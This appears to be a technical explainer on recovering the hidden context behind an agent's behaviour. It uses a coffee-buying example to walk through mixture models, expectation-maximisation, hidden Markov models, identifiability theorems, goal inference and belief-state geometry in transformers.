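# Learning the hidden context of an agent's behaviour, and inferring its goals

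## What is an agent's context, and what would it mean to learn it?

The hidden context of an agent's behaviour is the set of variables that determine how the agent acts at a given time but that an observer cannot see. For example, a commuter's route may depend on a road closure she heard about on the radio, and a program's output may depend on a task its operator typed in an hour ago. Researchers in several fields try to recover such variables from records of behaviour. Statisticians fit models with unobserved variables. Researchers in causal representation learning look for hidden variables and the causal links among them, while those in inverse reinforcement learning infer the goals that would explain an agent's actions. Researchers in machine theory of mind build programs that attribute beliefs and desires to the agents they observe. These fields overlap a good deal but sometimes use different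 terms for the same things.

Suppose a customer buys coffee three times a day, each time at café A or café B. On 5 days in 7, called A-days, she chooses A with probability 0.8 at each purchase. On the other 2, called B-days, she chooses A with probability 0.3. The three choices within a day are independent. The day types follow no calendar that an observer could look up, and the observer sees only the list of purchases. Over many weeks, about 66 per cent of the purchases are at A (5/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.657), but on any given day the probability of choosing A is either 0.8 or 0.3.

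### The agent, its policy and its beliefs

The customer is an agent, meaning a system (human, animal or artificial) that receives observations and chooses actions. Murphy (2024) describes this cycle in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how machines learn to act from reward. The agent keeps an internal state, uses it to pick an action, receives an observation from the environment and updates the state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. On an A-day the customer's policy is "A with probability 0.8".

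A reward function is the usual formal way to represent a goal. It scores situations and actions, and in the textbook account the agent follows the policy with the highest expected total score. In the simplest case Murphy gives, the reward is 1 if the agent has reached its goal state and 0 otherwise. An engineer who builds an agent can write down its reward function, but someone watching a stranger buy coffee can't see one, and can only assume that a simple function explains the purchases. That assumption is sometimes a poor one.

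The agent also has a world model, which is its model of how its environment works. This model may be explicit or only implied by the agent's choices. The customer's world model might include how long the queue at A gets around noon. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, or expects to result from an action, based on its world model. For an agent that sees only part of its environment, Murphy defines belief exactly as a probability for every possible state of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each new observation. Murphy calls this computation "wildly intractable" in general, so real agents can at best approximate it.

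### What the context contains

In the coffee example the context is the type of day. Write it as $c$, and write $\pi_c$ for the policy that goes with it. What the observer sees is a blend of the policies, weighted by how often each context occurs:

$$P(a) = \sum_c P(c)\,\pi_c(a)$$

What counts as the agent's policy depends a little on who is describing it. The customer may follow one fixed rule all year, with the type of day as one of its inputs, but to someone who cannot see that input, she appears to switch between two rules. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about hidden variables generally: a patient's DNA is hidden from a physician who prescribes without a test, but not from one who has the result. A context is therefore always hidden from a particular observer, and the barista at B might know what kind of day it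 is even if someone else watching the customer does not.

The context $c$ can include quite different things. It may include the state of the environment, as when the machine at A breaks down on B-days, or the agent's beliefs, since she may only think the machine has broken down. It may also include her goal or a task that someone has assigned her, such as buying for a colleague who prefers B. Repairing the machine would change its state, and hearing about the repair would change her belief, but neither would change her errand for the colleague.

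*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians whose beliefs about a town are set separately from the facts. Each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, which fall into six categories, and has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. Every place is in fact open, so when a pedestrian passes over a favourite destination that it believes is closed, only the false belief explains the detour. An observer could not explain it by checking which places are open.

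The literature uses "context" for both hidden and observed information. The hidden sense goes back at least to *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015). A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, and a reward. In Hallak and colleagues' model, a hidden parameter $c$ selects one such process from a family that shares the same states and actions. Their example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location and device, while the site records only the pages they open. Here the website is the learner and the visitor is part of its environment, the reverse of the coffee example, but the statistical problem of sorting records of behaviour by an unrecorded variable is much the same. The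 parameter stays fixed through an episode, just as the type of day stays fixed for three coffees. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) also describes extensions in which the context changes over time and each value depends on the last. Modelling a customer whose B-days came in runs would require one of these extensions.

In a contextual bandit, by contrast, the learner sees the context before it acts. Murphy's example is an advertising system that picks an advertisement to match the web page a user has open. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) has both a hidden state and a visible signal that the state generates, and it calls the visible signal the "context". *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does the same. Doering and colleagues use the word for the sample of a pedestrian's past walks that they feed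 to their model. A language model's context window is the stretch of text that the model can take in at one time, and anyone with the transcript can read it. All of these are observed inputs. Here, "context" always means the hidden context, and a "context representation" is a learned summary of an agent's history that stands in for it.

### The exclusive-or case

In the extreme case, an observer who leaves out the context can miss everything. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, considers an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a hidden variable $c$ that is also 0 or 1. The reward is the exclusive-or of the two, so it is 1 when the action and hidden variable differ and 0 when they match.

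| Action | Hidden variable | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If $c$ is a fair coin, tossed independently of the action, each action pays off half the time. Data on actions and rewards alone will then show no connection between them, however much is collected. Once $c$ is also recorded, the action determines the reward. The mutual information between action and reward is zero without $c$, and one bit given $c$ if the agent uses both actions equally often. If the coin were biased so that $c = 1$ in 70 per cent of cases, action 0 would pay off 70 per cent of the time and action 1 only 30 per cent, so some of the connection would show even without $c$.

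Schwarcz has in mind an agent that does not know $c$, but the case is just as difficult for someone watching an agent that does. Such an agent wins every time by picking whichever action differs from $c$. An observer who saw only the actions could easily mistake this perfect policy for a random one, because the actions look random without $c$.

Schwarcz calls variables like $c$ contextual because they mediate the dependence between action, observation and reward "while not being directly causal". The description of $c$ as a mediator is useful, but the claim that it is not directly causal is harder to accept. The reward in this example is computed from $c$ as much as from the action, and flipping $c$ would flip the reward.

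### Seeing, doing and causal models

That remark about reaching in relies on a distinction between watching a variable and setting it. A latent variable is one that appears in a model but that nobody observes directly. The type of day is latent, and so is whatever tips the customer towards B on a single afternoon in the middle of an A-day. A structural causal model lays out how each variable comes about. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, it has four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable that computes it from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the coffee example, let $u_0, u_1, u_2, u_3$ be independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

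$$c := \begin{cases}\text{A-day} & \text{if } u_0 < 5/7\\ \text{B-day} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad a_t := \begin{cases}\text{A} & \text{if } u_t < q_c\\ \text{B} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for purchases $t = 1, 2, 3$, with $q_c$ equal to 0.8 on an A-day and 0.3 on a B-day.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To force an A-day, we replace the rule for $c$ with the value "A-day" and let the purchases follow as before. The usual notation is $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ after someone sets $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ for its probability among the cases where $x$ happened to occur.

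The two can point in opposite directions, as in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues. A physician knows patients' ages, rescaled to be spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the data omit them. The physician gives treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if it is below some lower cut-off, say 0.2. In the records, a quarter of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do, because the physician gave treatment 0 only to people too old to recover on either. Yet 40 per cent of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared with 20 per cent if everyone received treatment 1. Age is the physician's context in the sense used here, because it determines the action. It also affects the outcome, so an observer who ignores it will wrongly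 conclude that treatment 1 is better.

### What structure adds

A neural network trained to predict the customer's next purchase will compress her history into a vector of numbers. This vector is a context representation, and it may be enough to predict well, but its individual numbers need not correspond to the type of day or to anything else with a name. Papers use "structured" to mean different improvements on a plain vector like this.

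The mildest is to give each meaningful factor its own variable, which machine-learning researchers call disentanglement. Doering and colleagues' model, for example, uses past walks to estimate a pedestrian's beliefs and preferences separately, then predicts the destination from those two estimates and the walk so far. To predict where the pedestrian would go if it believed a certain place was closed, one changes a single number and reruns the last step. When the researchers swapped in different preferences, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that matched them. Marking a place as closed also lowered its predicted probability, though "in a complex way". A comparison model trained on the same labels but without this separation predicted destinations about as well, so the main benefit of the separation was being able to edit the estimates. The separation also depended on the simulator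 supplying every pedestrian's true beliefs and preferences as training labels, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would have yielded them.

Structure can also mean that the context takes only a few discrete values. The customer has two regimes with nothing in between, and a model that assumes a small number of regimes has far less to estimate than one that allows any vector. Hallak and colleagues assume a small, known number of contexts. This assumption is wrong for a customer whose liking for A drifts gradually over the year.

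The most demanding version adds a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) distinguishes causal representation learning, which has to recover both the factors and the graph, from work on disentanglement, which looks for meaningful separate factors but leaves out any causal relations between them. Ordinary causal discovery starts with variables that somebody has already measured. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that causal representation learning has to extract the variables from raw measurements. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) joins discrete hidden variables by arrows and links each to a limited set of observed ones. In the graph that Doering and colleagues assume for the pedestrians, preferences affect the desired category,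 desire and belief together affect the destination, and the destination affects the path. Under that graph, a change of belief could alter the destination and path but not the preferences or desired category.

Separate variables are of limited use without an account of how they combine. Schwarcz tested this in a simulated task where several hidden variables jointly set the odds of each observation, but only one of them, the goal variable, affects reward. He compared a Bayesian observer that tracks the variables jointly with one that keeps a separate belief about each. The two agree about the goal variable after one observation, but their beliefs diverge as observations accumulate, and the observer with separate beliefs ends up confident in the wrong answer in a substantial share of runs. A fully trained recurrent network matched the joint observer's accuracy, while a network whose recurrent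 connections kept their random starting values did no better than the observer with separate beliefs.

### Three tasks

"Learning the context" can mean at least three things, each harder than the last. The first is predicting the next purchase. An observer who always guesses A is right 66 per cent of the time, and one who knew the type of day would be right 77 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't know the type can still use the day's earlier purchases. The third purchase is at A with probability 0.77 if the first two were at A, and 0.38 if they were both at B. Guessing the third purchase from the first two is right about 70 per cent of the time. An observer could do this from a table of past days, without knowing that there are types of day.

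It is harder to recover the two types, which means learning that there are two, that one has probability 0.8 and the other 0.3, and that they occur in the ratio 5 to 2. This is possible in principle only if these quantities are identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, exactly or up to stated ambiguities. Some ambiguities are harmless, such as which type is called "A-day" and which "B-day", since swapping the names throughout leaves the purchases unchanged. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* accordingly defines identifiability "up to a specified equivalence relation", and models that the data cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. Other ambiguities make it impossible to recover the types. If the customer bought only one coffee a day, with no order to her days, even an endless record would give only the figure of 66 per cent,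 and a customer with a single type of day and a 0.66 liking for A would produce the same record.

The hardest task is inferring what she wants. The three numbers behind her purchases describe what she does on each type of day, but a broken machine, a mistaken belief or an errand for a colleague could explain any of them. Doering and colleagues state that, for agents in general, any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and that outside a simulation nobody can supply the true ones to check against.

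## How can a hidden context be learned by watching an agent?

The simplest methods treat the context as a missing column in the record and fill it in with probabilities. Suppose an observer already knows the three numbers behind the customer's purchases. Before she buys anything, the probability of a B-day is 2/7, or about 0.29. If her first two coffees both come from B, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{B-day}\mid \text{B, B}) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{7}\times 0.7^2}{\tfrac{2}{7}\times 0.7^2+\tfrac{5}{7}\times 0.2^2}\approx 0.83$$

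She buys her first two coffees from B on 49 per cent of B-days but only 4 per cent of A-days, so seeing those two purchases is enough to make a B-day much more likely than an A-day, even though B-days are rarer.

### Sorting the days into types

A real observer doesn't know the three numbers. She could estimate them by counting if the days were labelled, but she needs the numbers to label the days by Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximisation starts from a guess and alternates between labelling the days and estimating the numbers. Here it fits a mixture model, in which each day comes from one of a few types and nobody records which.

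Suppose the record covers 700 days and matches the long-run proportions as closely as whole days allow. The observer assumes two types. She guesses that they are equally common, and that the chance of buying at A is 0.75 on an A-day and 0.25 on a B-day. Write $w$ for the share of A-days and $q_A$, $q_B$ for the two chances. In the expectation step she works out, for a day with $k$ of its three purchases at A, the probability that it was an A-day:

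$$r_k=\frac{w\,q_A^{k}(1-q_A)^{3-k}}{w\,q_A^{k}(1-q_A)^{3-k}+(1-w)\,q_B^{k}(1-q_B)^{3-k}}$$

| Purchases at A | Number of days | Probability of an A-day under the first guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 136 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 230 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 261 | 0.96 |

In the maximisation step, she counts each day fractionally. A day with two purchases at A counts as three-quarters of an A-day and one-quarter of a B-day. The fractions add up to about 461 A-days out of 700, so the new $w$ is 0.66. Those 461 days contain about 1,382 purchases, 1,134 of them at A, so the new $q_A$ is 0.82. The B-days contain the other 718 purchases, 245 of them at A, so the new $q_B$ is 0.34. She then repeats both steps with the new numbers.

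No round can make the record less probable under the model, but progress can be slow. In this example the second round moves $w$ only from 0.658 to 0.660, and the estimates need many more rounds to get close to the best-fitting values of 0.72, 0.80 and 0.30. The starting guess also matters. If the observer starts with $q_A$ equal to $q_B$, every day gets the same weight, both estimates become 0.66, and no later round separates them. She also has to choose the number of types herself. Whether the types can be identified depends on the model and the data, not on the algorithm.

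### Contexts that persist

The mixture model treats each day as independent of the others. But if the customer's B-days come in runs because a broken machine takes a few days to mend, yesterday's purchases contain information about today. A hidden Markov model allows for this. It has a set of hidden states, a probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a probability of each observation in each state.

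Suppose an A-day follows an A-day with probability 0.9 and a B-day follows a B-day with probability 0.75. The long-run ratio of A-days to B-days is still 5 to 2. If she buys all three coffees at B one day, and the observer knows nothing about the days before, the probability that it was a B-day is 0.94. The observer therefore starts the next day with a probability of 0.71 for a B-day (0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.1), rather than the 0.29 given by the mixture model. The observer then updates this probability by Bayes' rule after each purchase, as before.

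Expectation-maximisation can also fit this model, but to label a day it must combine a forward pass through the earlier days with a backward pass through the later ones. Taken alone, a day with two purchases at A and one at B has a 0.84 probability of being an A-day. If that day comes between two days on which she bought everything at B, the probability drops to 0.12. The algorithm estimates the chances of switching by counting each possible switch between neighbouring days in proportion to its probability.

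Animals and people seem to do something similar. A rat that learns to fear a tone in one chamber, then hears it without shocks in another until the fear fades, often becomes afraid again when it returns to the first chamber. In *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) explain this by proposing that the rat attributes the two phases to different hidden causes, so the second phase leaves the first memory intact. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Gradual Extinction Prevents the Return of Fear*. Less fear returned when they made the shocks gradually less frequent, which should give the rat less reason to infer a new cause. In people, Collins and Frank (2013), in *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, found signs that learners group stimulus–response rules into sets and reuse a set in a new situation without being told to. These results fit latent-cause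 inference well, although older theories, in which surroundings act as cues for retrieving memories, also predict the return of fear in the first chamber.

### Why copying the agent is not enough

Behaviour cloning skips the context and trains a network to copy the agent by predicting each action from the current observation. On the coffee record, a clone given one purchase at a time learns to buy at A 66 per cent of the time every day, which is wrong on both types of day. More data only makes the estimate of 66 per cent more precise, so the error remains.

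*Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023) gives an extreme case in which the hidden context confounds imitation, in the causal-inference sense. The state is a point on a sphere, the context is a random rotation, and the expert's action is the rotated point. For any one rotation, the state determines the action exactly. Averaged over all rotations, though, every action is equally likely whatever the state, so the best possible clone's output doesn't depend on the state. A network trained this way can map every observation to zero without losing accuracy, and its features are then useless for learning the expert's policy under any particular rotation.

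Their remedy is to predict the action from the observations before and after it, which they call inverse dynamics. Suppose the state moves by a linear rule, $s' = As + Ba + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise. Then

$$a = B^{+}(s' - As - \epsilon)$$

where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$, a matrix that undoes its effect on the action. The context has dropped out. It influenced which action the expert chose, but once both states are known, the action can be worked out from the physics alone.

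Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on six sets of simulated demonstrations, mostly of a robot arm seen through a camera. The hidden context was a goal position, a behaviour such as closing a door, or an ordered list of kitchen jobs. They pretrained an image encoder on 450 to 10,000 demonstrations of many tasks, froze it, and trained a small policy on top of it with 2 to 10 demonstrations of a single task. Of the pretraining methods they compared, only inverse dynamics consistently beat training from scratch. Its lead over behaviour cloning was large on the three sets where the task could not be inferred from the first image and mostly disappeared on the three where it could, as one would expect if hidden context were the problem for behaviour cloning. All the data came from simulators and competent demonstrators, so the size of the advantage with real-world data or less competent demonstrators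 is uncertain.

Inverse dynamics learns a good description of the environment *in spite of* the hidden context, so it doesn't learn the context itself. Only the last few demonstrations introduce the task.

The alternative is to give the network more past observations and actions. In the rotation example, a few pairs of observation and action from the same demonstration would reveal the rotation, just as a day's first two coffees give strong evidence about the type of day.

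### Compressing the past into a vector

A context encoder is a neural network that turns a stretch of history into a vector. A second network predicts what comes next from that vector and the current situation, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error. For the coffee customer, a vector of two numbers would be enough, one for how many coffees she has bought today and one for how many of those she bought at A.

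The natural target for the networks to predict is the agent's next action if the context changes how the agent behaves, or the next state or reward if it changes the environment. *MAVEN* (2026), a method for flying quadrotors whose dynamics vary, uses the second kind of target and adds two terms to the training loss. One pulls the encoder's vector towards a fixed bell-shaped distribution, which limits how much the encoder can memorise about the training conditions. The other pushes the vectors for different tasks apart, because an encoder can otherwise map every task to the same point.

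A vector can give low prediction error on past data and still omit information that matters about the task. The analysis in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the vector is nearly as good as the true task label for predicting the next state and reward. Any shortfall adds to the bound on the error in the agent's expected score.

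Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, build an encoder around a property of the exact calculation. Their agent acts in an environment with a fixed hidden context $c$, the setting that Hallak and colleagues defined. After $t$ steps, the probability of each context is

$$P(c\mid h)\;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{(s,a,r,s')\in h} P(s',r\mid s,a,c)$$

where $h$ is the history so far, a list of transitions in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. A product is the same in any order, so the order of the transitions contains no further information about $c$. MATE therefore passes each transition through a small network and adds up the results. To update its memory, the agent adds one more vector to the running total, whereas a standard transformer has to look back over a history that grows with every step.

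Hwang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a sum vector with enough entries keeps all the information the best policy needs. If each transition consists of $n$ numbers and an episode lasts $T$ steps, $2nT+1$ entries are enough. With 20 numbers per transition and 200 steps, that would be 8,001. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. In their experiments, MATE roughly matched recurrent networks and transformers on simulated walking robots, and did better on ten robot-arm tasks that the agent had to identify for itself. It also continued to perform well in mazes where the agent had to remember a clue along corridors of up to 600 steps. Those comparisons used only two or three training runs each.

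An observer watching an agent that knows the context can use the same product with one more factor per step, the probability $\pi_c(a\mid s)$ of the action the agent chose. In the coffee example, all the evidence about the context comes from that factor. The sum is less suitable for a context that changes. If the customer's B-days come in runs, last night's coffee is better evidence about this morning than one from last month, but a plain sum ignores the dates.

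### From latent intentions to goals

Videos of people doing chores contain no rewards, and usually no record of the actions in a form that a robot could copy. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, learn from such data by modelling what would happen if someone acted with a given intention. They define a function $V(s, s_+, z)$ that measures how likely an agent is to reach outcome $s_+$ from state $s$ if it pursues intention $z$, with later arrivals counting for less. They approximate it as

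$$V(s,s_+,z)\approx \phi(s)^{\top}\,T(z)\,\psi(s_+)$$

with one learned representation each for states, intentions and outcomes.

For each pair of successive video frames, the algorithm draws a candidate goal at random from the states in the data. It then checks whether the second frame is better placed for reaching that goal than the current estimates for the first frame predicted. If so, the step looks like one someone pursuing that goal would take, and the algorithm gives it more weight in updating $V$ for that intention. A single step can count towards many goals, so the method doesn't need to identify what the person in the video wanted. In a random environment, however, it treats steps that turned out well by luck as intentional. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this bias but did not find it a major problem in their experiments.

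They do this to obtain $\phi$, a description of states that makes later tasks easier to learn. They prove that a linear function of $\phi$ can represent the expected score for any reward, provided that the approximation is accurate and the agent acts on one of the modelled intentions.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, try to identify the goal behind a particular demonstration. Their agent first practises without any demonstrations. It picks a rarely visited state as a goal, tries to reach it, and stores the attempt. Because the agent chose the goal itself, the goal of every stored attempt is known, and a second network learns to infer the goal from the attempt. Given one demonstration by someone else, the agent infers a goal and then pursues it.

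The inference has to allow for the fact that people spend much of their time in places they don't want to be. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of a traveller who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding. An observer who scored goals by time spent would conclude that she prefers flying. Their calculation assumes a soft-optimal agent, which chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The probability of goal $g$ given a demonstration $\tau$ is then

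$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_g\Big)$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for pursuing $g$, and $Z_g$ sums the exponentiated reward over all possible trajectories. The $Z_g$ term corrects for goals that score well on almost any trajectory.

Wantlin and colleagues prove that their training objective recovers the right distribution over goals under these assumptions, and that an earlier method, which averages over the states in a demonstration, can pick the wrong reward. Their method also imitated demonstrators better than the earlier one in simulated reaching, pushing and walking tasks. But the demonstrators in those tests were programs trained to reach goals by a closely related algorithm, so they fitted the assumptions unusually well. In a harder test, the demonstrators were trained to run at a minimum speed or jump to a set height. The new method still did better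 than the earlier one, but only after the researchers widened the definition of a goal to include velocity and three-dimensional position.

### Predictors that track hidden states unprompted

All of these methods have a part set aside to represent the context as a list of types, a vector or a goal. A transformer trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence has no such part, but it may still learn to track hidden states. Research on whether transformers do this builds on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024).

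Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and then a 0 or 1 at random. Someone who knows the cycle but joins midway and sees 0 then 1 can be sure that the random symbol comes next. Someone who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give even odds on the next symbol, but the first observer knows that the one after it will be 0, while the second should give a 75 per cent chance of a 1. A good predictor therefore needs a probability for each hidden state, here each position in the cycle, and not just the odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state.

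If a source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a pattern that one can calculate in advance. For one such source, the pattern is a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from that source and used linear regression to look for the pattern in its internal activations. They found it in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

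A second source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol odds ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore represented distinctions between beliefs that did not affect its next prediction. These distinctions were spread across its layers, and the last layer alone did not contain the full pattern.

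*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends this result. It notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, and interprets a transformer's attention mechanism as moving information within the space of beliefs.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a network on a single stream of symbols that combined five hidden processes. Nothing in the symbols showed that there were five. Tracking every joint combination would take 242 dimensions, and tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained network used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. When the researchers made the processes interact, so that separate tracking was somewhat less accurate, the networks still began with separate tracking and added dimensions only later in training.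 A network may therefore start with the simplification Schwarcz warned about, keeping separate beliefs, which led his observer to make confident mistakes.

The networks in those studies had trained on the sources in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six ready-made open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Three of the four families of sources were new, so the language models are unlikely to have trained on them. They had to infer both how each source behaved and which state it was in. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression recovered the belief states from the activations with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source.

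Balcells and colleagues then altered the activations to match a different belief, and the predictions shifted towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the models use the information. However, the odds for the next letter are a linear function of the belief, so the edits may have worked by changing those odds directly. Whether the rest of the belief influences predictions further ahead is unresolved. The sources were also simple random processes, chosen for their distinctive patterns, with no beliefs or goals of their own.

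### What the training loss rewards

A model can predict well without learning the true hidden states. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The force law implied by its answers was nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems. They also trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then had them reconstruct the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the true one.

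This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that transformers keep distinctions with no effect on the next symbol, because the two studies measured different things. Shai and colleagues looked for information anywhere in the activations of a network trained on a small, fully known source. Vafa and colleagues looked at which distinctions a network relies on when learning a new task from a few examples. A network can contain a distinction and make little use of it. Othello also has far more states than a three-state source, which gives a network more opportunities to use shortcuts.

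Training rewards a model for distinguishing contexts only when doing so improves its predictions, as the coffee example shows. The usual loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to each actual purchase. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.66 has a loss of 0.93 bits per purchase, and one that could identify the type of day would reduce this to 0.77. Now suppose that half the B-days are due to a broken machine and half to an errand for a colleague, and that the customer buys at A with probability 0.3 on both. Splitting the B-days by cause would not reduce the loss, however different her reasons. If breakdowns lasted several days and errands only one, the split would reduce the loss, because today's cause would help to predict tomorrow's coffee.

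## When do observations determine the hidden structure, and how much data does it take?

An observer who records only the customer's first two coffees each day can never recover her two types of day, however long the record. The model has three unknowns: the share $w$ of A-days, and the probabilities $q_A$ and $q_B$ of buying at A on each type of day. The record supplies only two independent frequencies, namely how often a coffee comes from A and how often both do:

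$$w q_A+(1-w)q_B \approx 0.657,\qquad w q_A^2+(1-w)q_B^2\approx 0.483$$

Many sets of three numbers solve these two equations. For example, the two types could be equally common, with probabilities of 0.883 and 0.431 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. With two coffees a day, this model gives each outcome exactly the same probability as the true model does. A matching model exists for every share of A-days between about 30 and 89 per cent.

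A third coffee adds a third independent frequency, and the two models then differ:

| Purchases at A, out of three | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.384 |

The differences are small, so detecting them takes a long record. An observer who compared only the share of days with all three purchases at A would need about 7,800 days, or 21 years, before the gap reached two standard errors. The middle rows separate the models better, and a test that uses all four counts needs only about 390 days. Even with 700 days of data, the standard error is about 0.07 on the share of A-days, compared with 0.01 on the overall share of purchases at A.

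Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns is necessary to determine the unknowns, but not sufficient. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit the same data.

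### Why three views are enough

A view is an observation that is independent of the others once the hidden type is fixed, as each of the day's coffees is. With two views, the record is a table of joint frequencies, which can be written as the matrix product $M_1^{\top} D M_2$. Row $i$ of $M_1$ contains the probabilities of the first observation for type $i$, $M_2$ does the same for the second observation, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the types' shares. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse into the middle of this product leaves the table unchanged. Many of the resulting factors are still valid probabilities, so rival models fit the table equally well.

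A third view gives one such table for each of its values. Let $P_A$ be the table for days when the third coffee comes from A, and $P_B$ the table for days when it comes from B. Both contain the same $M_1$ and $M_2$, and only the diagonal part differs. When the matrices are invertible,

$$P_A P_B^{-1} = M_1^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}0.8/0.2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.3/0.7\end{pmatrix}(M_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

We can compute the left side from the record alone. Its eigenvectors, scaled so that their entries add up to one, are the columns of $M_1^{\top}$, (0.8, 0.2) for one type and (0.3, 0.7) for the other. These eigenvectors are unique because the eigenvalues, 4 and about 0.43, differ. The overall frequencies then determine the shares of the two types, leaving only the types' labels undetermined.

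Allman and colleagues build on a more general theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. For each view, let $I_j$ be the largest number such that any $I_j$ of the types have linearly independent probabilities for that view. Three views determine a model with $r$ types, up to swapping their names, if

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2$$

The coffee example just meets this condition, since $2+2+2=6$. With more than three observations, we can group them into three bundles and apply the theorem to those. $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ yes-or-no observations are enough, so five are enough for four types of day.

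That figure assumes that each observation has its own probability under each type. If the customer's morning, noon and evening coffees all follow the same probability, their order contains no information. Four types of day then have seven unknowns, and she would have to buy at least seven coffees a day. Allman and colleagues prove most of their results "generically", meaning for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, and special cases like this one can be among the exceptions. They also assume throughout that the observer knows the number of types.

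A customer who buys only one coffee a day can still be identifiable if her days have an order. In a hidden Markov model, the past, present and future observations are independent given today's hidden state, so they can serve as three views. Allman and colleagues prove that $2k+1$ consecutive observations generically determine a model with $r$ hidden states and $\kappa$ possible observations, provided that

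$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1}\ge r$$

For two types of day and two cafés, $k=1$ is enough, so the frequencies of all patterns over three consecutive days would reveal both types and the chances of switching between them, even at one coffee a day. Six types of day would take runs of eleven days with two cafés, but only three days with six cafés. Having more possible actions can therefore make up for a shorter history.

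### Continuous contexts and the rotation problem

A context can also vary continuously. Suppose the customer's behaviour depends on how hurried she is, $z_1$, and how tired she is, $z_2$. Assume these are independent standard Gaussian variables. The observer sees a record $x=g(z)$, where $g$ is unknown and may be highly nonlinear.

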